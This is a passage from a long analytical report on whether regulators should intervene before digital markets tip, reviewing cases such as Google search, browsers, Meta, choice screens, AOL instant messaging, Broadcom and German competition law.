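Luu, who has worked at Google and on Bing, considers the economists' case indefensible. Manne and Auer (2021) defend the economists in *The FTC Did Not ‘Fumble the Future’ in Its Google Search Investigation*, arguing that the lawyers made bad forecasts too, such as failing to foresee competition from voice assistants. Politico had listed among the staff's mistakes a prediction that advertising that tracks users had "limited potential for growth", and according to Luu's notes, the lawyers made a similar forecast. Some of the disputes were about measurement. The economists estimated that Google supplied 10 to 20% of the traffic to specialised search sites, while the lawyers cited 92% for the review site Yelp. The 92% figure left out Yelp's app, which handled 40% of Yelp's searches.

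Manne and Auer conclude that if almost everybody was wrong, the future was uncertain, and that uncertainty is a reason not to intervene. But the lawyers were right about mobile search. Uncertainty is also a much weaker argument against ending exclusive contracts than against a break-up, because the companies could have signed the contracts again if the FTC had changed its mind.

A better argument for the economists is that Google might still have won if the FTC had predicted the growth of mobile search perfectly and ended the exclusive contracts. Even the lawyers thought the carriers would stay with Google without exclusive terms, because Google earned them more money. Heyer doubted that any remedy could be both effective and proportionate.

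In Google's own account, *The 2012 FTC staff papers*, its competition lawyer Lipscomb (2021) emphasises that all five commissioners agreed that changes to Google's search engine had probably benefited consumers. But that finding was about the design of the results, not the contracts with phone companies. The public could not easily check the FTC's reasoning at the time, because its closing statement was only four pages long (Kluwer Competition Law Blog, 2021) and the forecasts about mobile search stayed largely hidden for eight years.

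### Can a test spot tipping in advance?

Several economists and authorities have proposed ways to detect a market that is about to tip. The most thorough is the Danish authority's list of eleven factors. The authority applied the list in retrospect to four markets, including search and used cars, and then made a preliminary attempt to look ahead at AI models. It acknowledges that regulators cannot act in time if they wait for two decades of hindsight. But explaining Google's success afterwards is much easier than picking Google out in 2001, so the retrospective results are weak evidence that the list can predict tipping.

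ESMT Berlin's *How do we stop digital market monopolies* describes a shorter test by the economists Özlem Bedre-Defolie and Rainer Nitsche. They ask four questions:

- Does anything reduce the value of a platform as it grows?
- Can smaller platforms gain users easily?
- Do smaller platforms appeal to at least some users?
- Does a platform benefit from a strong position in another market?

In 2021 they named ride-hailing, streaming, delivery and dating apps as markets that had not tipped but needed watching. The summary gives no probabilities or dates for these markets, so later events could hardly show whether the test was right.

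An article on ProMarket proposes watching the leading company's behaviour instead of its market share. Before a market tips, a company has to work to attract new users. Afterwards, new users keep coming even if it raises prices or spends less on attracting them. A regulator would therefore look for a sudden drop in marketing or similar spending while the number of users kept rising. Usefully, this test needs data from only one company.

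Two of the article's own examples weaken this appealing idea. AOL raised its subscription price in 1998 and still gained subscribers, so it would have looked like a permanent winner, yet it lost its internet access business to broadband within a decade. The article also counts the money Google pays for search traffic as effort to win users. Google's payments to Apple rose twentyfold between 2014 and 2022, so on that measure search, the best-known tipped market, would look contested. But a dominant company may spend heavily to keep rivals away as well as to win new customers.

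False alarms are a problem for checklists too. Frontier Economics' *Tipping in digital markets* points out that many markets have network effects, large scale and some lock-in but have not tipped. Price-comparison sites, for example, have not tipped, probably because they differ enough for people to use several. The example is fair, although Frontier advises companies in competition cases.

Brown and Morgan's auction experiment is the closest thing to a test that worked before a market tipped, but one correct result in one market doesn't validate it. The test also only works if identical goods are for sale on both platforms, which rules out most free services. A similar comparison was possible in search, because websites could earn money by showing advertisements from either Google or Microsoft. Amazon told the FTC that Bing's advertisements brought in half as much as Google's, a larger gap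 than the one between eBay and Yahoo. The agency had this information in its files in 2012, but Google had already won by then, and part of the gap may have reflected a better product.

To validate these tests properly, researchers would have to apply them to many markets at an early date, including those that stayed competitive, using only what people knew then. None of the tests has passed such a trial. Validation is also difficult because experts disagree about which markets tipped. Bedre-Defolie and Nitsche wrote that many social media markets had tipped to Facebook, but four years later the Danish authority concluded that social networking had not tipped.

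A test could be useful without being very accurate. The real error rates are unknown, but suppose for illustration that 20 out of 100 markets with strong network effects will tip, and that a test correctly flags 16 of them but also flags 24 of the other 80. Only 40% of the flagged markets would tip. If 60% of tipped markets become entrenched and 70% of those do more harm than good, as in the earlier illustration, the chance of harmful tipping is about 17% in a flagged market and 3% in an unflagged one. In the break-even calculation where late remedies recovered little, a cheap temporary order was worthwhile above 4% and a more expensive measure above 17%. A regulator could therefore reasonably use temporary orders in the flagged markets, even though most of them would not tip, and leave the others alone.

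## How reversible did dominance prove?

A regulator that does not act before a market tips can still hope that somebody will undo the result later. How early it should act depends heavily on how realistic that hope is. In the earlier break-even calculation, acting early was much harder to justify if a late remedy could recover most of the loss.

Rivals have overtaken some leading digital products, but Internet Explorer led for 13 years before that happened. Regulators' orders have had mixed results. The best-studied ones cut Google's share of mobile searches by less than one percentage point in Europe and by more than ten in Russia and Turkey.

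### Two browser leaders lost their place

Netscape Navigator came out in 1994 and soon had more than 80% of browser users. Microsoft released Internet Explorer a year later. Netscape charged about $50 for its browser and depended on those sales, while Microsoft gave its own away and signed exclusive deals with computer makers such as Compaq, Dell and IBM to preinstall it. By 1997 Internet Explorer was the default on Windows, which then ran about 90% of desktop computers. Internet Explorer overtook Netscape in 1999 and reached about 95% in 2004, according to the Danish Competition and Consumer Authority. Shares from before 2009 come from several sources and are rough.

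Microsoft then neglected its browser, releasing only one update between 2001 and 2006. Mozilla, which built on Netscape's old code, launched Firefox in November 2004, and Firefox gained users steadily until 2010. Google launched Chrome in 2008, and by 2012 it had passed Internet Explorer. In 2025 Chrome had 66% of users worldwide and Apple's Safari had 17%. Microsoft replaced Internet Explorer with Edge in 2015, but Edge has grown slowly even though it is the default on Windows.

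Users got better browsers, but most of the market passed from one very large company to another. Firefox did much to weaken Internet Explorer early on, but Chrome's arrival interrupted Firefox's rise. Google, Apple and Microsoft could each promote a browser through their own operating system or search engine, while Mozilla had neither. The Danish authority thinks the market has now tipped again, into a duopoly of Chrome and Safari. It is less confident about this than about search, because the duopoly is only about five years old and both browsers still have to keep improving.

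### Did the Microsoft cases help?

The US government sued Microsoft in 1998, alleging, among other things, that the company restricted rivals' access to the Windows interfaces that a browser needs to run well. In a 2001 settlement, Microsoft agreed to open more of these interfaces. The European Commission ordered similar disclosures in 2004. In 2009 it objected that Microsoft tied Internet Explorer to Windows, and the company settled by offering European users a menu of browsers.

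The Danish authority credits enforcement with a "central role" in ending Internet Explorer's dominance, mainly because it separated the browser from Windows. But the authority's own history of the market gives more weight to Microsoft's neglect of the browser and to better products from Mozilla and Google. The timing fits the second explanation better, because Microsoft did not show European users a menu of browsers until 2010, about six years after Internet Explorer's share had begun to fall. Chrome also took the lead worldwide, including in countries without the menu.

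The orders to open Windows were better timed, since the American settlement came three years before Firefox and seven before Chrome. They probably made entry easier, but nobody knows by how much, because there is no way to observe how Firefox would have performed on a less open version of Windows.

Supporters of the American case also argue that years of litigation made Microsoft too cautious to treat Google as it had treated Netscape. When nearly everyone used Internet Explorer, Microsoft could have made Google awkward to reach. The argument is plausible but hard to test. Even the lack of browser updates after 2001 is ambiguous, since Microsoft might have stopped development because it felt safe or because its lawyers were nervous.

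Scholars who disagree about the Microsoft case are partly talking about different markets. Manne and Auer, who think the fears behind the case were exaggerated, can point to browsers. Baker, who stresses Microsoft's lasting power, can point to desktop operating systems, where Windows kept its lead. Antitrust enforcement may have helped rival browsers without doing much to weaken Windows.

### From MySpace to Facebook to TikTok

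MySpace launched in 2003, had five million users a year later and became the most visited website in the United States around 2007. Facebook began at Harvard in 2004, admitted the general public in 2006 and overtook MySpace in 2008. MySpace had a cluttered design and too many advertisements. Its owner sold it in 2011.

The CMA doubted that the social media market had ever fully tipped to MySpace, which people often cite as proof that network effects do not protect a leader for long. MySpace led for only a couple of years while social media was growing quickly, so Facebook could win many people who had not yet joined a network. By 2020 the market was much more mature, and Facebook had led it for over a decade.

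Google had a harder task when it launched Google+ in 2011, because Facebook's network was already established. Google had money and a large audience, but Google+ offered little that Facebook did not, and Google closed it in 2019. Snapchat and TikTok succeeded by offering something different that people could use alongside Facebook. According to one estimate, the average social media user visits 6.8 platforms a month. The CMA found that 86% of TikTok's audience also visited Facebook.

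TikTok had 1.6 billion monthly users by the time of the Danish authority's 2025 guide, against 3 billion for Facebook and 2 billion for Instagram. Statcounter still put Facebook's share of social media at 62% in 2024. TikTok therefore didn't replace Facebook the way Facebook had replaced MySpace. It took a large share of people's time, and Meta responded by filling its own apps with short videos.

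### Why search stayed where it was

Part of the answer is that a browser's users gain little from other people using the same one, as long as websites work in all of them. In the earlier worked example, this means b is low, so a better product can beat a leader that starts with nearly all the users. While Netscape and Internet Explorer were competing, many sites did not work properly in both. The Danish authority attributes the later improvement partly to antitrust enforcement and partly to common web standards, which Mozilla promoted.

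Data also matter less for browsers than for search engines. Two people who type Nike's web address reach the same page in any browser, but if they search for Nike running shoes, they may get different results based on what the search engine knows about them. A browser maker can catch up by writing better software, while a search engine also needs data on rare queries.

Social networks have strong network effects, but people use several of them and want different things from each. Most people use only one search engine and want roughly the same thing from it. Search engines that stress privacy or plant trees with their profits have each stayed at around 1% of users or less.

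The leaders behaved differently too. Microsoft let its browser stagnate and MySpace annoyed its users, while Google kept improving its search engine after it had won. Smartphones then helped to unseat Internet Explorer because they came with a new default browser. They protected Google, which had already arranged to be the default search engine on most of them.

The authority's account of these three markets is reasonable, but the authority already knew how they had turned out, and the account can't show how much each factor contributed. Experimental evidence described below suggests that data may matter less today than the authority thinks.

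### The American ruling on Meta

On 18 November 2025, after a six-week trial over Meta's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, Judge James Boasberg ruled that the FTC had not proved that Meta held a monopoly. Wilson Sonsini's *Federal Court Doesn’t “Like” FTC Claim That Meta Is a Monopolist* calls this the government's first defeat on the merits in its monopoly cases against the largest technology platforms.

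The FTC argued that Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat and a small app called MeWe formed their own market, "personal social networking", where people keep up with friends and family. It put TikTok and YouTube in a separate market for video entertainment. Boasberg found that this division no longer made sense. Americans spent only 17% of their time on Facebook and 7% of their time on Instagram looking at content from friends, SpaceDaily reported. They mostly watched short videos that an algorithm had picked, much as they would on TikTok. Steptoe's *Musings on Meta* quotes the judge's finding that the four main apps had "evolved to have nearly identical" features.

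The judge also relied on evidence of what people do when they lose access to an app. Kellogg Hansen (2025), a law firm that represented Meta, lists field experiments, service outages and India's ban on TikTok, and says that together with usage data these showed "significant and persistent" movement between Meta's apps, TikTok and YouTube. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of features. But the usual test for defining a market is whether people would leave if a service became slightly worse or more expensive, and even a poor substitute gains users when a service disappears altogether.

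Meta was still far from an ordinary competitor. EMARKETER's *How TikTok and YouTube helped Meta beat FTC antitrust case* puts American adults' use of Facebook and Instagram at 38 minutes a day, about twice their time on TikTok. A year before the American ruling, the European Commission found Meta dominant in personal social networks in Europe. According to the Danish authority, the Commission's market included TikTok but left out YouTube. The two outcomes don't necessarily contradict each other, since the cases concerned different places and laws, but they show how much depends on which services an authority includes in the market.

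The date mattered as much as the market definition. Sullivan & Cromwell explain that the FTC had to prove Meta had a monopoly at the time of the ruling, whatever power it might have had when it bought Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. According to Hogan Lovells' *Federal judge says Meta is not a monopoly*, Boasberg accepted that apps for keeping up with friends "may have been a market unto themselves" in those years, or even when the FTC sued in 2020. But he wrote in the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* that the wall between social networking and social media "has since broken down".

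The FTC has appealed to revive its monopoly case against Meta. Meta told the appeals court in August 2026 that friends' posts now make up less than 15% of Facebook's feed and 5% of Instagram's (MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026)). The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, urged the court not to revive the case (Law360's *Chamber Says FTC's Meta Appeal Trying To 'Rewrite' Law*). In October the FTC again asked the court to reinstate it (MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026)).

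People who distrust early intervention can read the ruling as proof that competition emerges without regulators' help. TikTok grew without support from any authority, and its success changed what Meta offers its users. If Meta ever had a monopoly, it lost it to a new kind of product before the courts could end it.

The FTC may instead have come too late to prove a harm that had really happened. If a separate market did exist from 2012 to 2020, Meta may have had eight years or more without enough competition, and TikTok's later success doesn't compensate anyone for that. An independent Instagram might have challenged Facebook much sooner. The legal rule also penalises delay, because an authority that needs five years to get a case to judgment has to guess what the market will look like by then.

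Both readings fit the ruling, which did not decide whether Meta had a monopoly in 2012 or 2014. The ruling is good evidence that Meta faced serious competition by 2025, but weak evidence that waiting was harmless. Measuring any harm would require knowing what Instagram would have become on its own, which nobody can observe because Meta bought it.

### What happened when authorities ordered a choice

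Authorities have rarely broken up digital companies, but they have often tried to weaken these companies' control over defaults. The usual remedy is a choice screen, which asks users to pick a browser or search engine instead of giving them a preset one.

| Order | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| EU, browsers on Windows, 2010–2014 | Users saw a menu of browsers | 165 million installations from 795 million views |
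| Russia, search on Android, from 2017 | Users of old and new phones saw a menu of three search engines | Google lost more than 10 percentage points |
| Europe, search on Android, from 2019 | From 2020, buyers of new phones saw a menu during set-up | Google lost less than 1 point |
| Turkey, search on Android, from 2020 | Phone makers could choose another default | Google lost more than 10 points |
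| EU, browsers under the Digital Markets Act, from 2024 | Users saw a menu of browsers | Small browsers gained users, but overall shares hardly changed by early 2025 |

The Windows figure of about one installation for every five views may overstate the menu's effect, because it doesn't measure lasting use and some of those people would have installed Chrome or Firefox anyway. Microsoft also failed to show the menu on one version of Windows from May 2011 to July 2012. The mistake affected about 15 million users, and the Commission fined the company €561 million.

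The three Android orders are easier to compare because Decarolis, Li and Paternollo (2025), in *Competition and Defaults in Online Search*, estimated each order's effect by comparing the change in Google's share with the change in countries without such an order. The table shows their estimates.

The European Commission's 2018 decision required Google to change its practices in Europe. From April 2019, Google showed Android users a list of search apps they could add, but users still had to change the default themselves. From March 2020, anyone setting up a new Android phone chose among four search engines, and their choice became the default. Google always had one of the four places. The other three went to the companies in each country that bid the most for each user who picked them.

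Small search engines objected that the auction favoured companies that extracted the most money from their users. In September 2021 Google made participation free and lengthened the menu to as many as twelve search engines. Decarolis and colleagues report in their paper's online appendix that this made no significant difference. The largest competitor appeared on the menu more often, but Google's share did not fall.

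The European screen was weaker because people saw it only when they set up a new phone. In Russia, people who already owned an Android phone also got a menu, after a software update in April 2017. In an earlier version of the study, Decarolis, Li and Paternollo (2023) estimated that Google would have lost about 3 percentage points in Europe if every Android user had seen the menu, and a similar amount if the menu had always included the strongest local rival. Either change would have improved the screen, but the effect would still have been much smaller than in Russia.

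Russia also had Yandex, which by its own count already handled 55% of Russian searches in 2017, against Google's 40% (PYMNTS, *Russia*). Many Russians knew and liked Yandex, so the menu let them return to it. Google dominated only on Android phones there, and that kind of dominance is much easier to reverse than the 90% share of all searches it has elsewhere.

Instead of using a menu, Turkey's competition authority made Google remove terms that required phone makers to install its search engine as the default, and barred it from paying them to do so. Google submitted contracts that satisfied the authority in January 2020, and in May Yandex announced that it had become the default on Huawei phones. European phone makers had been free to leave out Google's search app since October 2018, but Google could still pay them to include it. Decarolis and colleagues suspect that these payments explain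 why so little changed in Europe.

The Turkish result probably makes the order look somewhat more effective than it was. Huawei had its own reason to look for alternatives, because American export restrictions had cut its new phones off from Google's apps in 2019. Google also withdrew its shopping comparison service from Turkey after a separate decision in 2020, which may have reduced searches on Google. Yandex has since lost its position on Huawei phones, which now use Huawei's own search service by default.

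Results under the Digital Markets Act are still limited. Several small browsers reported more users soon after the menus appeared in 2024. The Act also led Apple to allow browsers with their own engines on iPhones in the EU, although each developer needs Apple's permission. The Danish authority found no significant change in overall shares by early 2025 and thought it too early to tell whether people's habits would change permanently. The American remedies against Google are newer, and the two sides have asked for appeal hearings as soon as 9 December 2026 (Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*).

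### Why people stay with Google

A choice screen may have little effect because people prefer Google, or because they have never given anything else a fair trial. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, designed a field experiment to distinguish these explanations. They recruited 2,354 American desktop users, 96% of whom used Google for most of their searches, and recorded their searches with a browser extension for about two and a half months.

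One group had to choose a default search engine and got help setting it up, which is close to what a choice screen does. Only 1.2% of the Google users in this group picked Microsoft's Bing, a result about as small as the European one.

In another group, the researchers paid people to use Bing for two weeks and then let them choose freely. Of the Google users offered $10, 58% accepted, and a third of those kept Bing afterwards. That is about 19% of everyone offered the money, compared with the 1.2% who chose Bing without having tried it. Most of those who stayed said Bing was better than they had expected. Bing users who tried Google learned much less, presumably because they already knew Google.

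A third group was offered $10 to change their default to Bing for only two days, and 81% agreed. Nobody reminded them to change back. After two months, 46% of those who had switched were still using Bing. Of those who stayed, 38% said they preferred it and 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or could not be bothered.

Google's advantage therefore seems to come partly from users' inattention and partly from their inexperience with the alternative. The effort of switching hardly matters. But many people prefer Google. Even paying Google users $25 to use Bing for two weeks raised Bing's share among them only to 74%.

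From these results the researchers built a model of the American desktop market and used it to estimate the effect of several policies.

| Policy | Change in Bing's share | Effect on consumers |
|---|---|---|
| Remove inattention, switching costs and mistaken beliefs about quality | From 11% to 24% | Gain of $6 per person a year |
| Choice screen when people install Chrome | Up 1.3 points | Modest gain |
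| Make Bing the default in every browser | Up 39 points | Loss of $73 per person a year |
| Make Bing the default, then show a choice screen later | Up 15 points | Almost none |

Making Bing the default everywhere would move the most users, but many of them would be left using a search engine they like less. The delayed choice screen avoids most of that harm because people can try Bing before they decide. It is the most promising remedy in the table, but the researchers estimated its effect with a model and did not test the policy itself.

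Allcott and colleagues also estimated that if Google had to share its search and click data with Bing, the percentage of Bing results that people click on would rise from 23.5% to 24.8%. This would have very little effect on which engine people use. In the experiment, even reversing the order of Bing's results drove away few users, although the estimate is imprecise and the loss could be as large as nine percentage points.

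These findings seem to conflict with the Danish authority's view that data are the main reason for Google's position. The two can be partly reconciled, because data may have helped Google win in the 2000s while habit and unfamiliarity with rivals protect it now. Allcott and colleagues call their estimate of the effect of data speculative, and it covers only clicks and queries. Their model also leaves out the possibility that a rival would invest more in better search once it had more users.

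The experiment was also limited to desktop computers, and Kandula (2026) notes in *Competition by Design* that most searches take place on phones, where switching may be harder. The participants were better educated and richer than the average American. One of the five economists has consulted for Google in litigation, three used to work at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft supplied the Bing data. These ties could bias the results in opposite directions, and the small effect of an active choice matches what happened in Europe.

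### What AI has changed in search so far

AI assistants can answer many of the questions people used to type into Google. They could weaken Google much as TikTok weakened Facebook, by drawing people to a different kind of product instead of a better version of the old one.

Search engine market shares are a poor way to check whether AI has weakened Google's dominance. Statcounter compares search engines only with one another, by recording which of them send visitors to websites. If people took half of their questions to ChatGPT, Google could still keep 91% of what remained. Its 91% share in 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release, shows that Bing and other search engines had not gained much from AI, but it doesn't measure how many questions had left search engines altogether.

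ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in October 2025, so a large alternative to search engines exists. But many people use assistants to write, code or chat, and the user count does not measure how many requests replaced a search.

In its 2025 guide, the Danish Competition and Consumer Authority considered it too early to say whether AI would disrupt Google's position. ICLE (2025), a research centre generally sceptical of new regulation, told the CMA that search "differs markedly" from the market the CMA studied in 2020. In a later note to the OECD, the Danish authority mentions "the rise of AI-driven search", mainly because such search makes it harder to see how platforms rank businesses.

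None of this evidence shows that Google had lost its dominance by late 2026. AI has given people an alternative for many questions, but user totals and search shares cannot show how much searching has moved to AI. Meta survived the arrival of TikTok by adopting short videos, and Google may keep its users in a similar way, with Gemini and AI answers in its search results. The market would then be wider and more competitive, but Google would not necessarily be smaller.

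### How wide is the range?

Rivals overtook Netscape about five years after its launch, and they overtook Internet Explorer after it had led for 13 years. Facebook has been the largest social network since 2008, though in 2025 an American judge found no current monopoly. Nobody has overtaken Google in search. A regulator that relies on rivals to end a company's dominance should therefore allow for a wait of a decade or more, and for the possibility that it never happens.

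The experiment gives a rough estimate of r, the part of the loss that a late remedy recovers. Removing every friction would move 13 percentage points of the American desktop market from Google to Bing, and a choice screen on Chrome would move 1.3. If the loss is proportional to the share that Google owes to those frictions, r is about 10% for the choice screen. The delayed choice screen would move 15 points, more than removing every friction would, presumably because some inattentive people would stay with Bing although they prefer Google. A late remedy might therefore recover very little or nearly everything, depending on its design, but only the weaker design has a track record.

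This estimate leaves out slower innovation and higher advertising prices, which a shift in market share might not repair. It also applies only to search. A social network's dominance might be harder to reverse, because trying a rival for two weeks is not much use if your friends are not there.

The cases are also a biased sample. Netscape and MySpace are famous because they fell, and both led young markets that were still growing quickly. Including them makes dominance look easier to reverse than it usually is in a mature market. But excluding them creates the opposite bias. The Danish authority points out that, on a strict definition, a market that recovers may never have tipped at all. If researchers drop every market that recovered, the rest will look irreversible by definition.

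Authorities mostly impose orders on the most firmly established companies, often years after the market has tipped, so a poor record partly reflects how hard the cases were. The two orders that moved Google's share most came in countries where Yandex was strong enough to take advantage of them, and in Turkey Yandex's complaint started the case. Regulators in markets without a comparably strong rival should expect a result closer to the European one.

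## What did early intervention achieve, and what did it cost, where it was tried?

Choice screens and other late remedies mostly failed to weaken Google's dominance in search, but this does not show that earlier action would have worked. Authorities have seldom acted before a market tipped, so there are few cases to check. In the clearest one, an American regulator predicted in 2001 that AOL would dominate the next generation of instant messaging, but AOL lost ground. European authorities have achieved more with early orders, but those orders targeted companies that were already dominant.

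### The forecast about AOL

In January 2000 AOL, then the largest internet provider in the United States, announced a merger with Time Warner, which owned cable networks, television channels and a film studio. Time Warner held communications licences, so the merger needed approval from the FCC, the American communications regulator. The FCC approved it a year later with conditions, including one about instant messaging.

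About 150 million people worldwide had registered for AOL's messaging services. Each messaging company kept a database of its users' names and who was online, and its users could reach only the people in that database. AOL's database was larger than all its competitors' combined. In 1999 several competitors had tried to connect to it, and AOL had blocked them.

The FCC reasoned that when several networks are about the same size, each gains by connecting, because a company that refuses cuts its own users off from most other people. If one network is much larger, refusing does little harm to its own users, who can already reach most people, but it badly hurts users of the smaller networks. Some of them switch, and the large network grows further. The FCC expected AOL to carry this advantage into video calls and other services that needed fast connections. AOL's users could keep their contacts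 when they moved to the new service, and Time Warner's cables and programmes would give it a further lead.

The FCC also compared the risks of acting and waiting. If advanced messaging never became important, it thought, intervention would do "little, if any, harm". If Microsoft and Yahoo became serious challengers, AOL would want to connect with them and the condition would not matter. But if the FCC waited and AOL won the market, the government might have to supervise the service for decades, as it had supervised telephone companies. The FCC also rejected a general rule for all messaging companies, because AOL might have won before the rule was ready. The FCC did not always favour early action, and when AT&T bought the cable company MediaOne, it had considered conditions to protect broadband competition premature.

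The condition left ordinary text messaging alone. Faulhaber, in *Network effects and merger analysis*, describes it as a duty to connect future generations of the service but not the present one. (He was one of the FCC's advisers on the merger.) AOL Time Warner could not offer new video services that used its messaging database over its own broadband lines until it did one of the following:

- adopt a recognised technical standard that let other services connect to its own
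- sign a contract to connect with one significant competitor, and with two more within 180 days
- prove that circumstances had changed enough to make the condition unnecessary; if it relied on market shares, it had to show that it had not been dominant for four months in a row

AOL needed "clear and convincing" evidence to use any of these exits. The condition would in any case expire after five years.

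### What happened to AOL's lead

AOL used the third exit in April 2003. The FCC's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2003) gives the shares on which it relied.

| Date | AOL | Microsoft | Yahoo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early June 1999 | 100% | Not yet launched | Not yet launched |
| March 2000 | 75.3% | – | – |
| October 2000 | – | 10.7% | 14.0% |
| December 2000 | 61.5% | – | – |
| November 2002 to February 2003, average | 58.5% | 22.2% | 19.3% |

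In July 2003 the FCC voted to lift the condition. It reasoned that when a growing market tips, the largest company should gain market share, or at least users. AOL was losing both. Its monthly audience fell by 2% between October 2002 and February 2003, while Microsoft's grew by 10% and Yahoo's by 4%.

The condition cannot have caused most of AOL's decline, because most of the decline came before it. AOL lost almost 14 percentage points in the nine months before the end of 2000, and only 3 in the next 26 months. The comparison is rough because the firm supplying the figures changed its method in October 2002. The decline was visible at the time. AOL had sent the FCC a news article headlined "AOL's Lead in Instant Messaging Arena Dwindles", which the FCC cited in its order, but for other points. The FCC thought small competitors might be attracting users with promotions, or entering the market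 in the hope that the government would make AOL connect with them. That was possible, but Microsoft and Yahoo had both launched their services before AOL announced the merger.

The FCC probably also overestimated the value of a large network. It suggested that a messaging company's strength might grow with the square of its market share, an idea close to Metcalfe's law. By that measure, AOL would have been about 19 times as strong as Yahoo in late 2000, yet Yahoo was gaining on it. People who mostly write to a few friends need the network those friends use, which may not be the largest one.

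Users could also belong to two networks at once. The FCC had dismissed this in 2001 because keeping several accounts and contact lists was a nuisance, and it argued that people who put up with that must badly want to reach everyone. In 2003, when about 20% of AOL's users had a second messaging service, it treated the same habit as a sign that nobody was locked in. Both interpretations are reasonable, so the evidence is hard to use for a regulator that has to decide quickly.

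Commissioners Copps and Adelstein voted against lifting the condition. In *Statement of Commissioners Michael J. Copps and Jonathan S. Adelstein, Dissenting*, they pointed out that AOL still had more users than all its competitors combined, and that its share had risen in the last of the four months. They also objected to figures that mixed consumers with businesses, which often use messaging only among their own staff and care less about network size. These were fair criticisms of a petition that had to meet a high standard of proof. But even Faulhaber and another former adviser, who urged caution, accepted that two stable competitors had made tipping less of a danger.

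The politics had also changed. Michael Powell, who had opposed the condition as a commissioner, now chaired the FCC. In 2001 he had complained that the condition concerned "a product that does not as yet exist", according to InternetNews' *FCC to Lift AOL Video IM Ban*. In his 2003 *Statement of Chairman Michael K. Powell*, he wrote that events had confirmed his view.

He was right about the forecast, but we can't tell from this case whether forced interoperability would have helped, because AOL never connected its service with its rivals' to get the condition lifted. It stayed out of the new video services instead, and its users went without them. In 2001 the FCC had assumed that strong rivals would make AOL want to connect, and that the condition would then do no harm. By May 2003 Microsoft and Yahoo both offered video chat, but AOL still hadn't connected, so the FCC was keeping the largest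 messaging company out of that market.

Nobody seems to have measured that loss. It was probably small, since few homes had fast connections and AOL's customers could use a competitor's video chat for free. The FCC also corrected its mistake fairly quickly, four months after AOL asked and about halfway through the five years. By the earlier break-even formula, the condition did little harm but also prevented little, because the danger it addressed was not developing. Skype, which became the best-known service for video calls, launched nine days after the FCC published its decision to lift the condition, and AOL closed its messenger in 2017.

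### Broadcom settles within a year

To issue an interim order, a European authority has to predict how a dominant company's conduct will affect competition, but not which company will win a new market. The Commission issued nine such orders between 1982 and 2001, according to a list from the College of Europe, and the next was the Broadcom order of October 2019.

The European Commission's *Case AT.40608* (2019) required Broadcom to stop applying the near-exclusive terms in its contracts with six makers of television boxes and modems, and not to replace them with equivalent ones. The Commission feared that competing chip makers would otherwise leave the market or become insignificant. It had originally treated Broadcom as dominant in four chip markets but included only three in the order, so even this fast procedure left time to correct part of the case.

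Broadcom went to court in December 2019, but in April 2020 it offered to settle. It wanted to remain free to require customers to buy up to half their chips from it in exchange for discounts and other advantages. Some of the competitors and customers who commented on the offer warned that in a market with a few large tenders, a 50% target could lead customers to buy far more than half from Broadcom. The Commission agreed, and Broadcom dropped the target for Europe and extended its promises from five years to seven. The European Commission's *Case AT.40608* (2020) made the promises binding on 7 October 2020, less than a year after the interim order.

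*Statement by Executive Vice-President Margrethe Vestager on the Commission decision* argued that interim measures make settlement talks more efficient because the market cannot deteriorate in the meantime. This is plausible because a company that can continue a profitable practice during an investigation gains from delay, and an interim order removes that gain. Google and the Commission discussed a settlement over shopping results from 2012 to 2014 while Google kept its practice, and the talks failed. The Google and Broadcom cases can't prove the point, and Broadcom may have had other reasons to settle.

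The settlement went further than the interim order. It covered all of Broadcom's direct customers instead of six, and it limited Broadcom's contracts worldwide except in China. But National Law Review's *The European Commission Accepts Narrow Commitments to Resolve Broadcom Investigation* (2020) criticised it for covering only a few kinds of chip and giving companies outside Europe less protection.

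The order clearly ended the contract terms early and probably hastened the settlement, but its effect on competition is unknown, including whether it saved any competitors. Internet and television providers hold tenders for this equipment roughly every 18 months to two years, and several years pass between a chip order and delivery, so the Commission could not have seen much effect on sales by the time it closed the case. The settlement also meant that the Commission never had to prove an infringement.

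According to Houthoff's *A rare show of force* (2026), Vestager called the Broadcom order "a sign of things to come" and did not expect to wait another 18 years for the next one. It came almost seven years later, against Meta.

### Google and the French publishers

In July 2019 France passed a more ambitious law, which gave press publishers the right to charge for the reuse of their articles online. Google responded that it would show extracts and pictures from French news sites only if the publishers let it do so for free. Most agreed because they depended on visitors from Google.

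In April 2020 the French competition authority ordered Google to negotiate payment in good faith within three months of a publisher's request, and to leave the display of articles unchanged in the meantime. A Paris appeal court largely upheld the order that October. Google signed a framework agreement with a large group of newspapers in January 2021, but the authority found that it had not negotiated in good faith, and in July 2021 fined it €500 million for disobeying the order. Google made binding promises in June 2022. In March 2024 the authority fined it another €250 million for breaking some of them, partly because it had used publishers' articles for its AI assistant, then called Bard, without telling the publishers.

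Publishers got paid, probably much sooner than they would have without the order, but the authority was still disputing the terms four years later. An authority can easily check whether Google still displays an article as before, but will find it much harder to judge whether Google has offered a fair price in good faith. The case also had little to do with tipping. Google had dominated search for well over a decade, and the order changed how it shared money with publishers, not its position in search.

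### Germany's rule against tipping

Germany has a rule for the stage at which the FCC tried to intervene. Section 20(3a) of its competition act, in force since January 2021, applies to platforms and networks with "superior market power" over smaller competitors, which is easier to prove than dominance. Such a company may not hinder competitors from building their own network effects if this creates a serious risk of substantially restricting competition on the merits. A platform that punished customers for also using a rival could break the rule even if its market share was too small for an ordinary abuse case.

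The German competition authority does not appear to have prohibited anything under this anti-tipping rule so far. It has based its main recent cases against the largest technology companies on a separate power that took effect at the same time. Competitors can also invoke the rule in private lawsuits, but it has not yet led to a major case whose effect on a market anyone could study.

This has at least two possible explanations. Companies may have avoided the forbidden conduct, which would mean the rule is working, or the authority may find it too hard to show that a market is in danger of tipping. Oxera expected this difficulty when the rule was new. As an example of how badly experts can misjudge digital markets, it cited Robert Metcalfe, after whom Metcalfe's law is named, who predicted in 1995 that the internet would collapse the following year. The number of cases can't show which explanation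 is right, so Germany's experience is not yet evidence for or against acting before a company becomes dominant.

### What economists have measured

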